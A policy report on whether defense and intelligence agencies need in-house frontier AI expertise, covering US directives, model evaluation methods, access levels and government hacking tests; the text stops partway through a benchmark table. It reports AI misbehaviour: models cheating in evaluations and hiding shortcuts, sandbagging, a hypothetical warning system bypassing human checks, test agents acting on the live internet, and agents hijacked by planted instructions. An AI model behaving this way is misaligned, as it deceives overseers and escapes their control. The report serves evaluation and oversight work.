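# Whether national security agencies need in-house frontier AI expertise

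## The question and the choices open to an agency

Defense ministries and intelligence services now use artificial intelligence models that private companies build. A handful of companies, most of them American, make the most capable ones. In-house frontier AI expertise is the ability of an agency's own employees to test, adapt or train such models. An agency that lacks this expertise has to borrow or buy it from the companies, a civilian testing institute, or outside experts with security clearances. Most of the public evidence on how agencies choose comes from the United States, and the United Kingdom offers the closest comparison.

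Agencies already depend heavily on AI companies. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reported that US defense officials had added two more companies' products to the system their staff use for generative AI. Vinh Nguyen was the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz, another former official, he describes a technology that the country "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

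When a ministry buys an aircraft, it can write a specification and check the finished machine against it. An AI model's abilities have no such specification, because they emerge from training and its engineers discover many of them afterwards by testing the model. The agency therefore needs someone to tell it what a model can do, where it fails and how an enemy could exploit it, and to do so again for each new version.

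LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a study of how the US government could call up AI experts in an emergency, includes a hypothetical case in which the Pentagon deploys a classified system to watch for strategic threats. The system starts to issue alerts based on unreliable data. It also bypasses the rule that two human analysts must confirm each alert, which it never did in testing. Commanders act on alerts that they believe people have checked. While the commanders wait, experts have to find out whether an adversary fed the system false inputs, someone tampered with it, or the model itself has gone wrong.

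An agency might naturally ask the company that built the model for help, but the two may no longer be on good terms. Nguyen recounts that Anthropic, a leading US developer, refused to drop limits on lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance from its Pentagon contract. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. An office that had relied on Anthropic's engineers to explain the company's model would have lost both the model and the engineers' help.

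### Models, tests and access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was one. "General-purpose" means the same model can translate an intercepted message, write software and summarize a budget. Newer models overtake frontier models within months.

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out random. In training, a program repeatedly runs text through the model, measures how badly it predicted each next piece, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later rounds reward the model for useful answers and finished tasks. Anyone who has the trained weights can run the model, alter it and look inside it without the developer's help, which is why governments worry about theft. In another of LawAI's scenarios, hackers steal the weights of a model with strong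 biological design skills and post them online, and several groups try to download and run it. Some developers publish weights deliberately. An agency can examine these open-weight models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, without asking anyone's permission.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. An intelligence service might fine-tune a model on its own translated intercepts so that it works better on a dialect that is rare online. Fine-tuning takes some of the same skills as training a frontier model from scratch but costs a tiny fraction as much.

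An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A tester might give a model a hundred programs, each with a known security flaw, and count the flaws it finds. The count depends on the tester as well as the model. The same model might find twenty flaws when given only a bare instruction and sixty when given better instructions, a debugging tool and several tries at each program. Drawing out that better performance is called elicitation, and a tester who does it badly may report that a dangerous model is harmless. Red-teaming tests a model by attacking it. A red team might hide a command inside a document, ask the model to summarize the document, and see whether the model carries out the command.

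How much a tester can learn also depends on access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to the model itself into black-box, grey-box and white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds access to material around the model, which it calls "outside-the-box".

| Access | What the tester gets | An example of its use |
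|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Put hacking problems to a version that does not refuse them |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probability the model gave to each word | Get a steadier score from the same number of questions |
| White-box | Weights, all internal activity and the means to fine-tune | Retrain the model on hacking problems to see whether an ability was lying hidden |
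| Outside-the-box | Source code, training data and the company's own test results | Check whether the test questions were in the training data |

An ordinary customer has black-box access to the public version, with its safeguards switched on. Anything beyond that is privileged access, including a black-box trial of a version without safeguards. Outsiders get privileged access at the developer's discretion, as *Frontier AI Auditing* notes, and often get only black-box access. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside testers, one of them the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that limited access and short windows produce false negatives, meaning tests that miss a dangerous ability the model has. Their paper reviews earlier work and doesn't measure how many abilities such tests miss. Companies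 also have reasons to limit access, since a tester with deep access could leak design secrets or use an unrestricted model for an attack.

### The agencies and their secrets

Four kinds of organization make up the core of national security. The largest are the defense ministries, such as the Pentagon (also called the Department of War since September 2025) and Britain's Ministry of Defence. Signals intelligence services, such as the NSA in the United States and GCHQ in the United Kingdom, intercept foreign communications and protect their own governments' networks. Human intelligence services, such as the CIA and MI6, recruit people who pass them information. Nuclear weapons laboratories design warheads and keep them working. The American ones are Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, and the British one is the Atomic Weapons Establishment.

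The official American boundary is looser. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), one of two AI directives from that June, covers the Department of War, the intelligence community and any other agency that uses national security systems or has some national security role. Even the Treasury could qualify under that wording, since it now shares the lead on a classified test of models' hacking skills.

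These bodies differ widely in expertise. Horizon's guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* credits the NSA with one of the government's deepest pools of technical cyber talent, and the weapons laboratories with secure buildings and deep knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Other agencies with important tasks under the June directives have at most a handful of full-time AI staff. Horizon places experts in federal offices and so has a reason to stress the shortage, but LawAI's interviews with practitioners also found government teams small and overextended. The NSA's deputy director would like access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.

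Much of this work requires a security clearance, which a government grants after a background investigation and which allows the holder to see classified information up to a given level. In the United States, only citizens can get one. According to LawAI, a clearance usually takes several months at the Secret level, and six months to more than a year for Top Secret with access to the most closely held intelligence. The NSA and other intelligence services often require that higher level and a polygraph test.

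Testing whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon requires security clearances, because the tester needs questions whose answers are secret and people who can recognize a right answer. A company's engineers mostly cannot write or mark such a test. The agency's weapons scientists can, but they may know little about elicitation. In 2024 Anthropic and the US Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories, ran what Horizon describes as the first evaluation of a frontier model in a Top Secret setting.

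### Four suppliers

An agency can draw first on its own staff, the only people who both know its missions already and work under its daily direction. LawAI argues that the US government could not keep hundreds of specialists on staff at private-sector salaries, and that the people with the most current knowledge are those who work on the newest models, mostly outside government.

Many of those people work for the AI companies, which employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security alone. They know how their models were developed and can examine them without asking anyone's permission, but they also profit when the agency buys from their employers.

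A civilian testing institute is a public body outside the defense and intelligence services that evaluates models for the whole government. Britain's is UK AISI. The American one, in the Commerce Department, had by November 2026 been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This report calls it CAISI, after its previous name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither institute's position is secure. CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that UK AISI would not get OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models to test.

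Cleared outsiders include the national laboratories; think tanks such as RAND; federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are privately run laboratories that work for a US agency over the long term; and independent evaluators, whose business is testing models. They also include reservists, experts who keep their ordinary jobs and serve when the government calls. NSPM-11 orders work to begin on a reserve of this kind. Contractors operate the weapons laboratories for the Department of Energy, so the laboratories are close to in-house staff for that department, but for the NSA or the CIA they are outside suppliers with their own management and other clients.

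### Four tests

Cost is the easiest test to state. It includes salaries, computing power, secure buildings and the months a new recruit may spend waiting for a clearance. A borrowed expert can look cheap simply because someone else pays for these.

A supplier is independent from industry if it can give an unwelcome answer without losing income or access. A company that evaluates its own product has trouble meeting this standard, and an outside evaluator may too if the developer can decline to invite it back.

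Speed includes how long it takes to get an answer and to bring in people who can give one. Under the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers may choose to show the government certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. LawAI found that even expedited federal hiring routinely takes three to six months. An agency that starts recruiting when a model arrives will not have a tester until well after the 30 days are over.

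The risk of capture is the danger that a public body comes to serve the interests of those it should judge. Capture can result from money, the hope of a later job, reliance on one source of information, or a shared outlook. Unlike a lack of independence, it happens slowly and to the agency itself. An office staffed entirely by its own employees can pass the independence test on paper and still gradually be captured if most of them expect to join the company whose models they evaluate.

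A supplier that does well on one test may do badly on another. The companies' engineers may well give the fastest answers, but they are the least independent. Permanent staff do not answer to anyone in industry, but they cost the most to keep. All four tests also apply only to a supplier that can do the work, and whether it can depends on the judgement the agency has to make.

### A weak claim and a strong one

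People who say that agencies need in-house expertise may be making a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that agencies need employees who can test models, which means designing evaluations, eliciting a model's full capabilities, attacking it as an adversary would, and judging whether other people's results are credible. The strong claim is that agencies need employees who can train models.

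*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, comes near to the weak claim. It argues that only the federal government can and should fully assess AI systems for abilities that bear on national security. But the federal government includes CAISI, which is in the Commerce Department, so a reader could accept the whole argument and still conclude that the testers belong there, with the NSA and the Pentagon reading their reports. Supporting the weak claim also requires showing that an agency cannot get at least one kind of judgement from any outside supplier it can trust, in time and at a tolerable cost.

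An agency also needs some expertise of its own to borrow expertise from others, which is a minimal argument for the weak claim that does not depend on the suppliers' faults. LawAI, which argues for calling in outsiders during a crisis, reports that government hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to recruit and assess AI specialists quickly. An agency in that position cannot easily tell a good adviser from one who is merely confident. This supports having a few capable people in-house, but it does not show that an agency needs a full testing team.

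The strong claim is that an agency needs staff who know how to train models, which is narrower than a proposal that the government build its own rival to the companies' models. Such staff could spend their working day fine-tuning an open-weight model or checking a company's account of how it trained its own. Defending the strong claim requires naming a judgement that a skilled tester with good access would get wrong for lack of experience in training models.

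American policy leans toward the weak claim but does not rule out the strong one. NSPM-11 calls for agencies to adapt commercial or open-source technology, and permits them to develop AI internally where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. It also orders them to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit technical AI talent, but does not specify whether the recruits should be able to train a model. As Nguyen reads the policy, the government cannot outbuild the companies, so it is building the means to check them, with its own evaluators, computing power and test range. *After Mythos*, from the think tank IAPS, goes a little further. It proposes that the Department of Energy buy its own computing power and negotiate access to frontier models, so that government teams can do safety and security research on them in secure facilities. The teams would work on models that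 companies had trained, but depending on their access, some of the research could require people who know how to train one.

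## Which judgements an agency must make, and the skill each takes

The decisions an agency faces determine whether it needs people who can test models, people who can train them, or neither. It must choose which model to buy and whether to allow it onto a classified system. It may also have to decide whether a new model is dangerous, assess a model built abroad, or find out why a system has gone wrong. Different officials make these judgements, some with months to decide and others with hours, and the AI skill they need varies widely.

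### Four levels of skill

The least demanding skill is questioning other people's results. An official reads a test report from a company or an institute and asks how many tries the model had at each problem, what tools it could use, and whether the test problems had appeared in its training data. This takes no programming, and a good statistician or weapons tester already knows much of what to ask.

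Running tests is harder. The tester has to write problems that nobody has published, build the software that lets a model act on a practice network, and get the model to perform at its best. They also have to notice when a technical fault, such as a tool crashing halfway through, has lowered the score.

People who can fine-tune a model and examine its internals can study more than its answers. They might retrain it to stop refusing requests, or record its internal activity while it works and look for signs that it recognizes a test. They need white-box access and computing power as well as skill.

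The ability to train a frontier model belongs to a team more than to one person. The team chooses and cleans the data, keeps a run going across thousands of chips, and diagnoses problems when the run goes badly. Its members could usually do the less demanding work too, but not always well. For example, an engineer who has spent years on training runs may be a mediocre red-teamer.

These levels measure skill with AI, but most judgements also take knowledge of the subject. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that at least three developers had privately told the NSA and CAISI of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work. The government needed mathematicians who understood codes to judge how serious the news was, and the NSA already employed such mathematicians. Experience of training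 models would have helped with the narrower question of whether the companies were right to believe they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power.

### Five judgements

Procurement staff and the office that will use a model normally choose which one to buy. They need to know how well each candidate does the job, what it costs and the supplier's terms. Outside tests can provide some of this information. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, that grades models in select areas. If a published test resembles the job, an official who can question the results knows enough to buy. An intelligence service that wants a model to translate intercepts has to run its own trial, on intercepts its linguists have already translated. Such a trial needs less elicitation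 than a test for danger, because the buyer wants to know how the model performs for ordinary staff. The buyer usually has weeks or months to decide, and can correct a mistake if the contract is short.

Before a model goes onto a classified system, an official responsible for that system's security has to accept the risk. The evidence the official needs depends on where the model runs and what the agency connects to it. DiMolfetta points out that an agency may use a model through a service the company controls or install a version in a government environment. In the first case, the official must also ask who can change the model and when. The America First Policy Institute cites research in which attackers hijacked AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, by hiding instructions in ordinary emails, documents or web pages. The attackers could then make an agent run unauthorized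 code or hand over sensitive files. A general test of the model can't show how much damage such an attack would do on a particular network, so someone has to attack the model in the setup the agency will use and repeat at least part of the test for each new version. The amount of work grows with the number of models, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* reports that the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks.

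The NSA's director is responsible for deciding whether a new model's hacking ability makes it dangerous. If the model breaks into a well-defended practice network, testers have good reason to call it dangerous, but they learn much less if it fails, because poor elicitation may have hidden the ability. Someone who can run tests may therefore be able to establish that a model is dangerous, but ruling the danger out with any confidence takes people who can fine-tune the model and test it again. They may have to do all this within 30 days.

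A foreign developer is unlikely to answer questions or grant special access. But if it publishes its weights, American analysts have better access to its model than to most American ones. They can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, as a hostile group would, and then measure what it can do. They have to work quickly because everybody else can download the model on the same day. If the weights are secret, the analysts have only the public version and whatever spies collect, and skill in fine-tuning helps them little. Estimating what a foreign laboratory will build next is a different task, and an analyst who has run a large training job would probably be better at interpreting a stolen training log.

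After an incident, the commander or office in charge must first decide, often within hours, whether to switch the system off. To find out why the hypothetical warning system issued false alerts and bypassed human checks, an investigator could feed the logged inputs into a clean copy of the model. If only the deployed copy misbehaves, someone may have altered its weights or the software around it. If both copies misbehave, the inputs or the model itself may be at fault. A capable tester can make this comparison if the agency kept the logs and can get a clean copy. Explaining why the model broke a rule it had followed in testing may take someone who can examine its internals. In October 2026 the NSA (2026) joined CAISI and other bodies in advising organizations on preparing for and managing AI incidents, but general advice can't replace an investigator who knows the system.

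| Judgement | Who decides in the United States | Main evidence | Time | Lowest skill that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model to buy | Procurement staff and the office that will use it | Performance on the agency's tasks, price, terms | Weeks to months | Questioning results; running tests if the task is secret |
| Approving it for a classified system | The official responsible for the system's security | Attacks on the model in its actual setup | Weeks, again for each version | Running tests |
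| Deciding whether a new model is dangerous | The NSA's director, for hacking | Best performance that testers can elicit | Up to 30 days | Running tests to show danger; fine-tuning to rule it out |
| Assessing a foreign model | Intelligence agencies | Published weights, or collected intelligence | Days, if the weights are public | Fine-tuning and examining internals |
| Diagnosing an incident | The commander or office in charge | Logs and a clean copy of the model | Hours to days | Running tests to narrow the cause; examining internals to explain it |

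The skill matched to each judgement is an estimate for typical cases, and poor access can make extra skill useless. None of the five judgements requires staff who can train a frontier model, although forecasting a foreign program comes close.

### What the June directives assign

The executive order of June 2, 2026 addresses the danger from hacking. It gave the Treasury, the NSA (acting for the Pentagon) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for scoring models' hacking skills. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides which models meet it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*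 (2026) criticizes this arrangement, in which the director both helps set the standard and applies it.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development will qualify for the designation, and can then provide it early. The developer may decline to provide it, but Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* explains that it cannot refuse the designation. If it withholds the model, the NSA may have to wait for the release and judge the version that customers get. An earlier draft of the order envisaged 90 days of early access, but President Trump refused to sign it. The final order allows up to 30 days, which leaves much less time to fine-tune a model and retest it. It does not specify whether "access" includes the weights.

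The government finished its voluntary framework by August 3, two days after the order's deadline, according to a Reuters report relayed in PYMNTS's *White House Finalizes Voluntary AI Cybersecurity Testing Framework* (2026). The White House did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed at the White House, reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to fix what the testers find. The framework excludes open-weight models, though Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering including them.

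After the framework was finished, the government still had to decide who would do the testing. In mid-August the White House was still finalizing the roles of NIST and CISA, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). VandeHei reported that by December the NSA was examining unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. He names no source for this, and the order disclaims any power to license models. He also says the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the top models. If he is right, the NSA's in-house team is already making the hardest of these decisions for the whole government.

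NSPM-11, which Trump signed on June 5, covers the wider use of AI in national security. Most of its tasks were due within 90 or 120 days, by September 3 or October 3.

| Task | Who is responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for secure computing, including an AI test range | The president's science adviser and budget director, with the Pentagon, Energy Department, intelligence director and NSA | September 3 |
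| Standard methods for testing and evaluating AI | The Pentagon, through the NSA's director, and the intelligence director | October 3 |
| Strategy for AI risk, with baseline security practices | The intelligence director, the Pentagon and the NSA's director | October 3 |
| Faster buying from several vendors | The Pentagon, the intelligence director and heads of agencies with intelligence arms | October 3 |
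| AI course for national security staff | The intelligence director and the Pentagon | October 3 |
| Collection and analysis of foreign AI | The intelligence director | None |

An agency may have met its deadline for these tasks without any public sign of it, because the test methods go to White House officials for review and the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate". The test range is further off than its 90-day deadline suggests, because that deadline applied to a plan that "should" include a range, and building it depends on money from Congress.

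The course comes closest to teaching staff to question results, since it must cover what current models can and cannot do. Incident diagnosis gets less attention. The memorandum defines "AI incident response", but its public text doesn't assign the job to anyone. A classified annex, due on September 3, could do so.

Under the memorandum, agencies should prefer commercial models but may develop their own where those do not fit. They may also customize a model themselves, which in practice often means fine-tuning it. Checking whether a company has met its contract may take similar skill. In its client alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements. One principle is that AI must be "steerable", which the memorandum defines as the ability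 to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives. An agency that requires this needs someone who can tell whether the company has delivered it, and a tester who sees only the model's answers may not be able to.

### The case for an informed buyer

The argument that a government must be able to judge its contractors is much older than AI. By 1962 the United States was spending over $10 billion a year on research and development, more than 80 percent of it through outside institutions. President Kennedy asked his budget director, David Bell, to review this contracting. The review became the Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), known as the Bell Report. Bell and his co-signers, who included the defense secretary and the head of NASA, wanted the government to keep relying heavily on contractors.

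Bell and his colleagues argued that officials who answer to the president and Congress must decide what work to do, who should do it and at what cost. Officials who don't understand the technical choices will tend to approve whatever their advisers recommend. The government therefore needs enough competence that "outside technical advice does not become de facto technical decisionmaking". Bell's group wanted the government to be a "sophisticated buyer" that knows what it wants and how to get it.

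They also warned that a series of individually sensible contracts could together erode the government's ability to manage any of them. Contractors were drawing good scientists away from government laboratories with better pay and more interesting work. They thought some activities would probably need a direct federal capability, such as technical support for choosing contractors, regulation, and technical work closely tied to military operations. Buying a model, designating one as dangerous and diagnosing a failed warning system fit that list fairly well.

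Kennedy (1962), in *Letter to the President of the Senate*, approved the report, and a panel of the Defense Science Board (1962) mostly agreed with it. Seven years later, congressional auditors found in GAO's *Need for Improved Guidelines in Contracting for Research With Government-Sponsored Nonprofit Contractors* (1969) that the share of spending going to outside institutions was about the same. That does not prove that the government's own skill declined. Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (2021), a blog post, notes that a 1966 review rated government laboratories as comparable to industry. But it also argues that the Pentagon's new budgeting system took away in-house organizations' own budgets and favored large contractors.

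Advocates now make much the same case about AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* argues that without technical staff to assess commercial and frontier systems independently, the government will struggle to evaluate their performance and keep control of critical capabilities. The group cites reports that the Pentagon can't reliably identify which of its people have AI skills or which jobs need them, but it doesn't name a purchase that went wrong as a result. The America First Policy Institute wants experts who know what agencies should buy, how to fit it into their systems, and what new capabilities mean for strategy.

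A House draft of the annual defense bill would require people in critical procurement jobs to demonstrate their proficiency, including in AI, and completing a course would not be sufficient proof. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that this would improve the skills of the people who buy and oversee AI but not those of the technical workforce that builds it. The requirement may be enough for choosing an ordinary office model, but it would not give an agency anyone who can attack a model on a classified network.

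The comparison with 1962 is imperfect because the Bureau of the Budget was writing about companies that depended on government orders. One aircraft maker, Martin, made 99.2 percent of its 1958 sales to the military. The military commissioned weapons and supervised their development, whereas an agency that buys a frontier model usually chooses among products that companies built mainly for other customers. The agency has less development to supervise, but it also has less power to demand changes and no detailed specification to check the product against. Agencies therefore have more reason now to be able to test the finished product, and less reason to understand every step of its development.

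A good argument against requiring every agency to have people who can train frontier models is that judging work takes less skill than doing it. A linguist can mark a model's translation without knowing how to train the model, and a network defender can see that a model has broken in. Bell and his colleagues conceded that nonscientists could make some technical decisions, as long as they understood the issues. The argument is weaker where the result is hard to see. Nobody can mark an ability that a model has not shown, or tell from a wrong alert alone what caused it.

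Judgement may also depend on practice. According to Acquisition Talk, Bell told Congress in 1962 that the government finds out which skills to keep only during development work, so its own work has to overlap with its contractors'. Similarly, a tester who never builds anything may not know which shortcuts a developer is likely to take. But the overlap can be modest. In the weapons programs of that era, government laboratories did a fair amount of the research on subsystems and components but left the most sophisticated complete systems largely to industry. An agency could get comparable practice by fine-tuning open-weight models and building its own tests.

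## What testing a model can show, and what takes the ability to train one

A model may fail a test only because the tester posed the task badly, so most of the skill in evaluation is in avoiding false results. People can learn nearly all of that skill without training a frontier model. The exceptions are mostly judging how a company trained its model and predicting what its next one will be able to do.

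### A hacking test, step by step

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* is one of the clearest public examples of a government team measuring how well a model can hack. Such a team must first decide which attack it is worried about. UK AISI assumed that someone had already got the model into a company's network and told it to attack the company, so the test could not show whether the model could have broken in from outside. An inexperienced team might skip this decision, run a popular set of hacking puzzles and report the score as "hacking ability", but a commander could not tell from that score which networks were at risk.

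The team then needs tasks that resemble the attack. UK AISI uses capture-the-flag challenges, short puzzles in which the model has to exploit a flaw in a system to find a hidden string of characters. Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the expert-level ones, which no model could complete before April 2025. Because each puzzle tests one skill and a real attack combines many, the institute also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to gaining full control.

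If the solution to a task is online, the model may look it up. CAISI recounts that Scale AI, another evaluator, saw scores fall by about 15 percent after it blocked a single website that hosted many of the benchmarks. If a task is broken, the model may fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. Experts also make mistakes when setting up tests. UK AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that in July 2026 agents in one of its hacking tests took unauthorized actions on the live internet, after the team had misconfigured some runs, left internet access open and set up no live monitoring.

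The next step is elicitation. The model needs tools for running commands, safeguards that do not block the task, and a generous budget of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on "The Last Ones". The institute later reported in *More compute, more capability* that no model finished it on fewer than 30 million. A team that stopped each attempt at 10 million to save money would have reported that Mythos Preview could not take over the network.

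Models also behave differently from one attempt to the next. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. If the true success rate is 30 percent, a team has a 70 percent chance of seeing no full success in one run and a 34 percent chance of seeing none in three. Ten attempts were enough to show that the model could take over the network, but three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

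Someone must then read the transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and did. Researchers Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, describe how the center used an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating. In at least 4.8 percent of runs on one hacking benchmark, the model had "succeeded" by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. On the other two benchmarks they list, each kind of cheating produced false successes in at most 0.3 percent of runs. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked for cheating sometimes tried prohibited shortcuts, and that asking the model afterwards did not reliably reveal them.

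Cheating by a model can greatly distort a test result. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person takes. METR's usual method, which counts runs where the model broke the rules as failures, gave 11.3 hours. Leaving those runs out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. A team that looked only at the automatic scores would have arrived at the largest figure without knowing that it depended on how the cheating was counted.

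Transcripts also help explain failures. Mythos Preview could not complete UK AISI's second practice network, which imitates an industrial plant. It got stuck on the plant's ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack the industrial equipment. IFP, a think tank that wants more money for CAISI, notes that evaluators may have to read through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it failed because a question was flawed.

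Testers make a score meaningful by comparing it with human work. UK AISI estimates that "The Last Ones" would take a person 20 hours. For its short puzzles, UK AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Those estimates could be too high or too low. A model that finishes one 20-hour attack cannot necessarily do everything that takes a person 20 hours, because models fail at some things that people do quickly.

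The final report should state the limits of the result. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given access. The institute's practice network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. An inexperienced team might have left out that limit, or treated the 3 in 10 result as the most the model could do.

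### How much the setup changes the result

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments whose rules the model must work out. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, reports on its *Results* page that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in November 2026. Scores depend heavily on the setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

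The two setups differed mainly in what information the model retained. The standard one kept only the notes the model selected. The adapted one preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations so that it could reuse earlier work. The adapted run cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard run. OpenAI had found the problem that summer, when GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores puzzled its staff. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to the preserved reasoning and the compression.

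Which score matters depends on the purpose of the test. An office that wants to know how well a model will serve its staff should test it in the setup they will use, while an agency assessing how dangerous the model is should test it in the best setup a determined attacker could build. The agency's testers have to find that setup first.

The token budget matters just as much in hacking tests. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports work with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8 percent of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. UK AISI warns that a model with 5 percent success at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million, enough to make a model that seemed safe seem dangerous.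 *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper behind the institute's practice networks, compared seven models and found no level at which extra computing stopped helping.

Another measure of the effect is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best recent models on UK AISI's short hacking tasks, this rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the token limit went from 2.5 million to 50 million. The larger limit is not very expensive. An average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so a hundred tasks with ten attempts each would cost around $10,000. Extra budget rarely made much difference until November 2025, so a team that still uses the smaller limit probably has not noticed that the models have changed.

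Stricter scoring can lower a model's test results. Suppose a model answers each question in a test correctly 98 percent of the time, and its errors are random. If testers pass it on a question only when it is right ten times in a row, its score falls to about 82 percent. An official approving a model for a classified warning system should care about the lower figure, since even one wrong alert may be unacceptable. A hacking test should instead count a task as solved if the model succeeds in any of several attempts, because an attacker can often keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

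### What each kind of access reveals

An agency with only customer access to a model can learn how it responds to requests. That covers much of what the agency needs to know, including whether the model translates well and whether hidden instructions in a document can hijack it. But when the model refuses a request, testers can't see what it could have done, and a weak prompt may also hide what it can do. Using a version without safeguards solves most of the problem with refusals but doesn't help with weak prompts.

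A tester can fine-tune a model on a few solved examples of a task at which it seems weak, then give it new ones to see whether it had an ability it wasn't showing. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025), a study of models that underperform in tests, suggests that further training can bring out ability that prompting misses. Training can also teach a model a skill it lacked, but if a few examples produce a very large improvement, the ability was probably there already.

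A tester may find out why a model gave an answer by examining its internals. One method is to record the model's internal activity on many examples of two kinds, such as true and false statements, and train a small program to tell them apart. The tester then runs that program on the case in question. The program may have learned to recognize something that merely accompanies false statements, such as an unusual style of writing, so it is better at finding suspicious cases to investigate than at proving anything. Fine-tuning is usually a more direct way for an agency to rule out a danger, while access to internals helps more when the agency needs an explanation.

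All this takes skill, but it is much closer to ordinary machine-learning engineering than to training a frontier model. Someone who has fine-tuned open-weight models for a few years could do it. Getting the necessary access to a model is often harder, unless the developer has published the weights.

### What a government team can do with open weights

CAISI has tested several Chinese models without needing help from their developers. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent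 of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. An agency could decide from these figures whether its contractors may use DeepSeek.

The next evaluation shows more of the method. In May 2026 CAISI reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it ran on rented cloud servers with the settings that DeepSeek recommends. To check that it had set the model up properly, it first reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores. It then used nine benchmarks, which it had chosen before seeing the results. They covered hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and these seven give the pattern:

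| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from some of the tasks) |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
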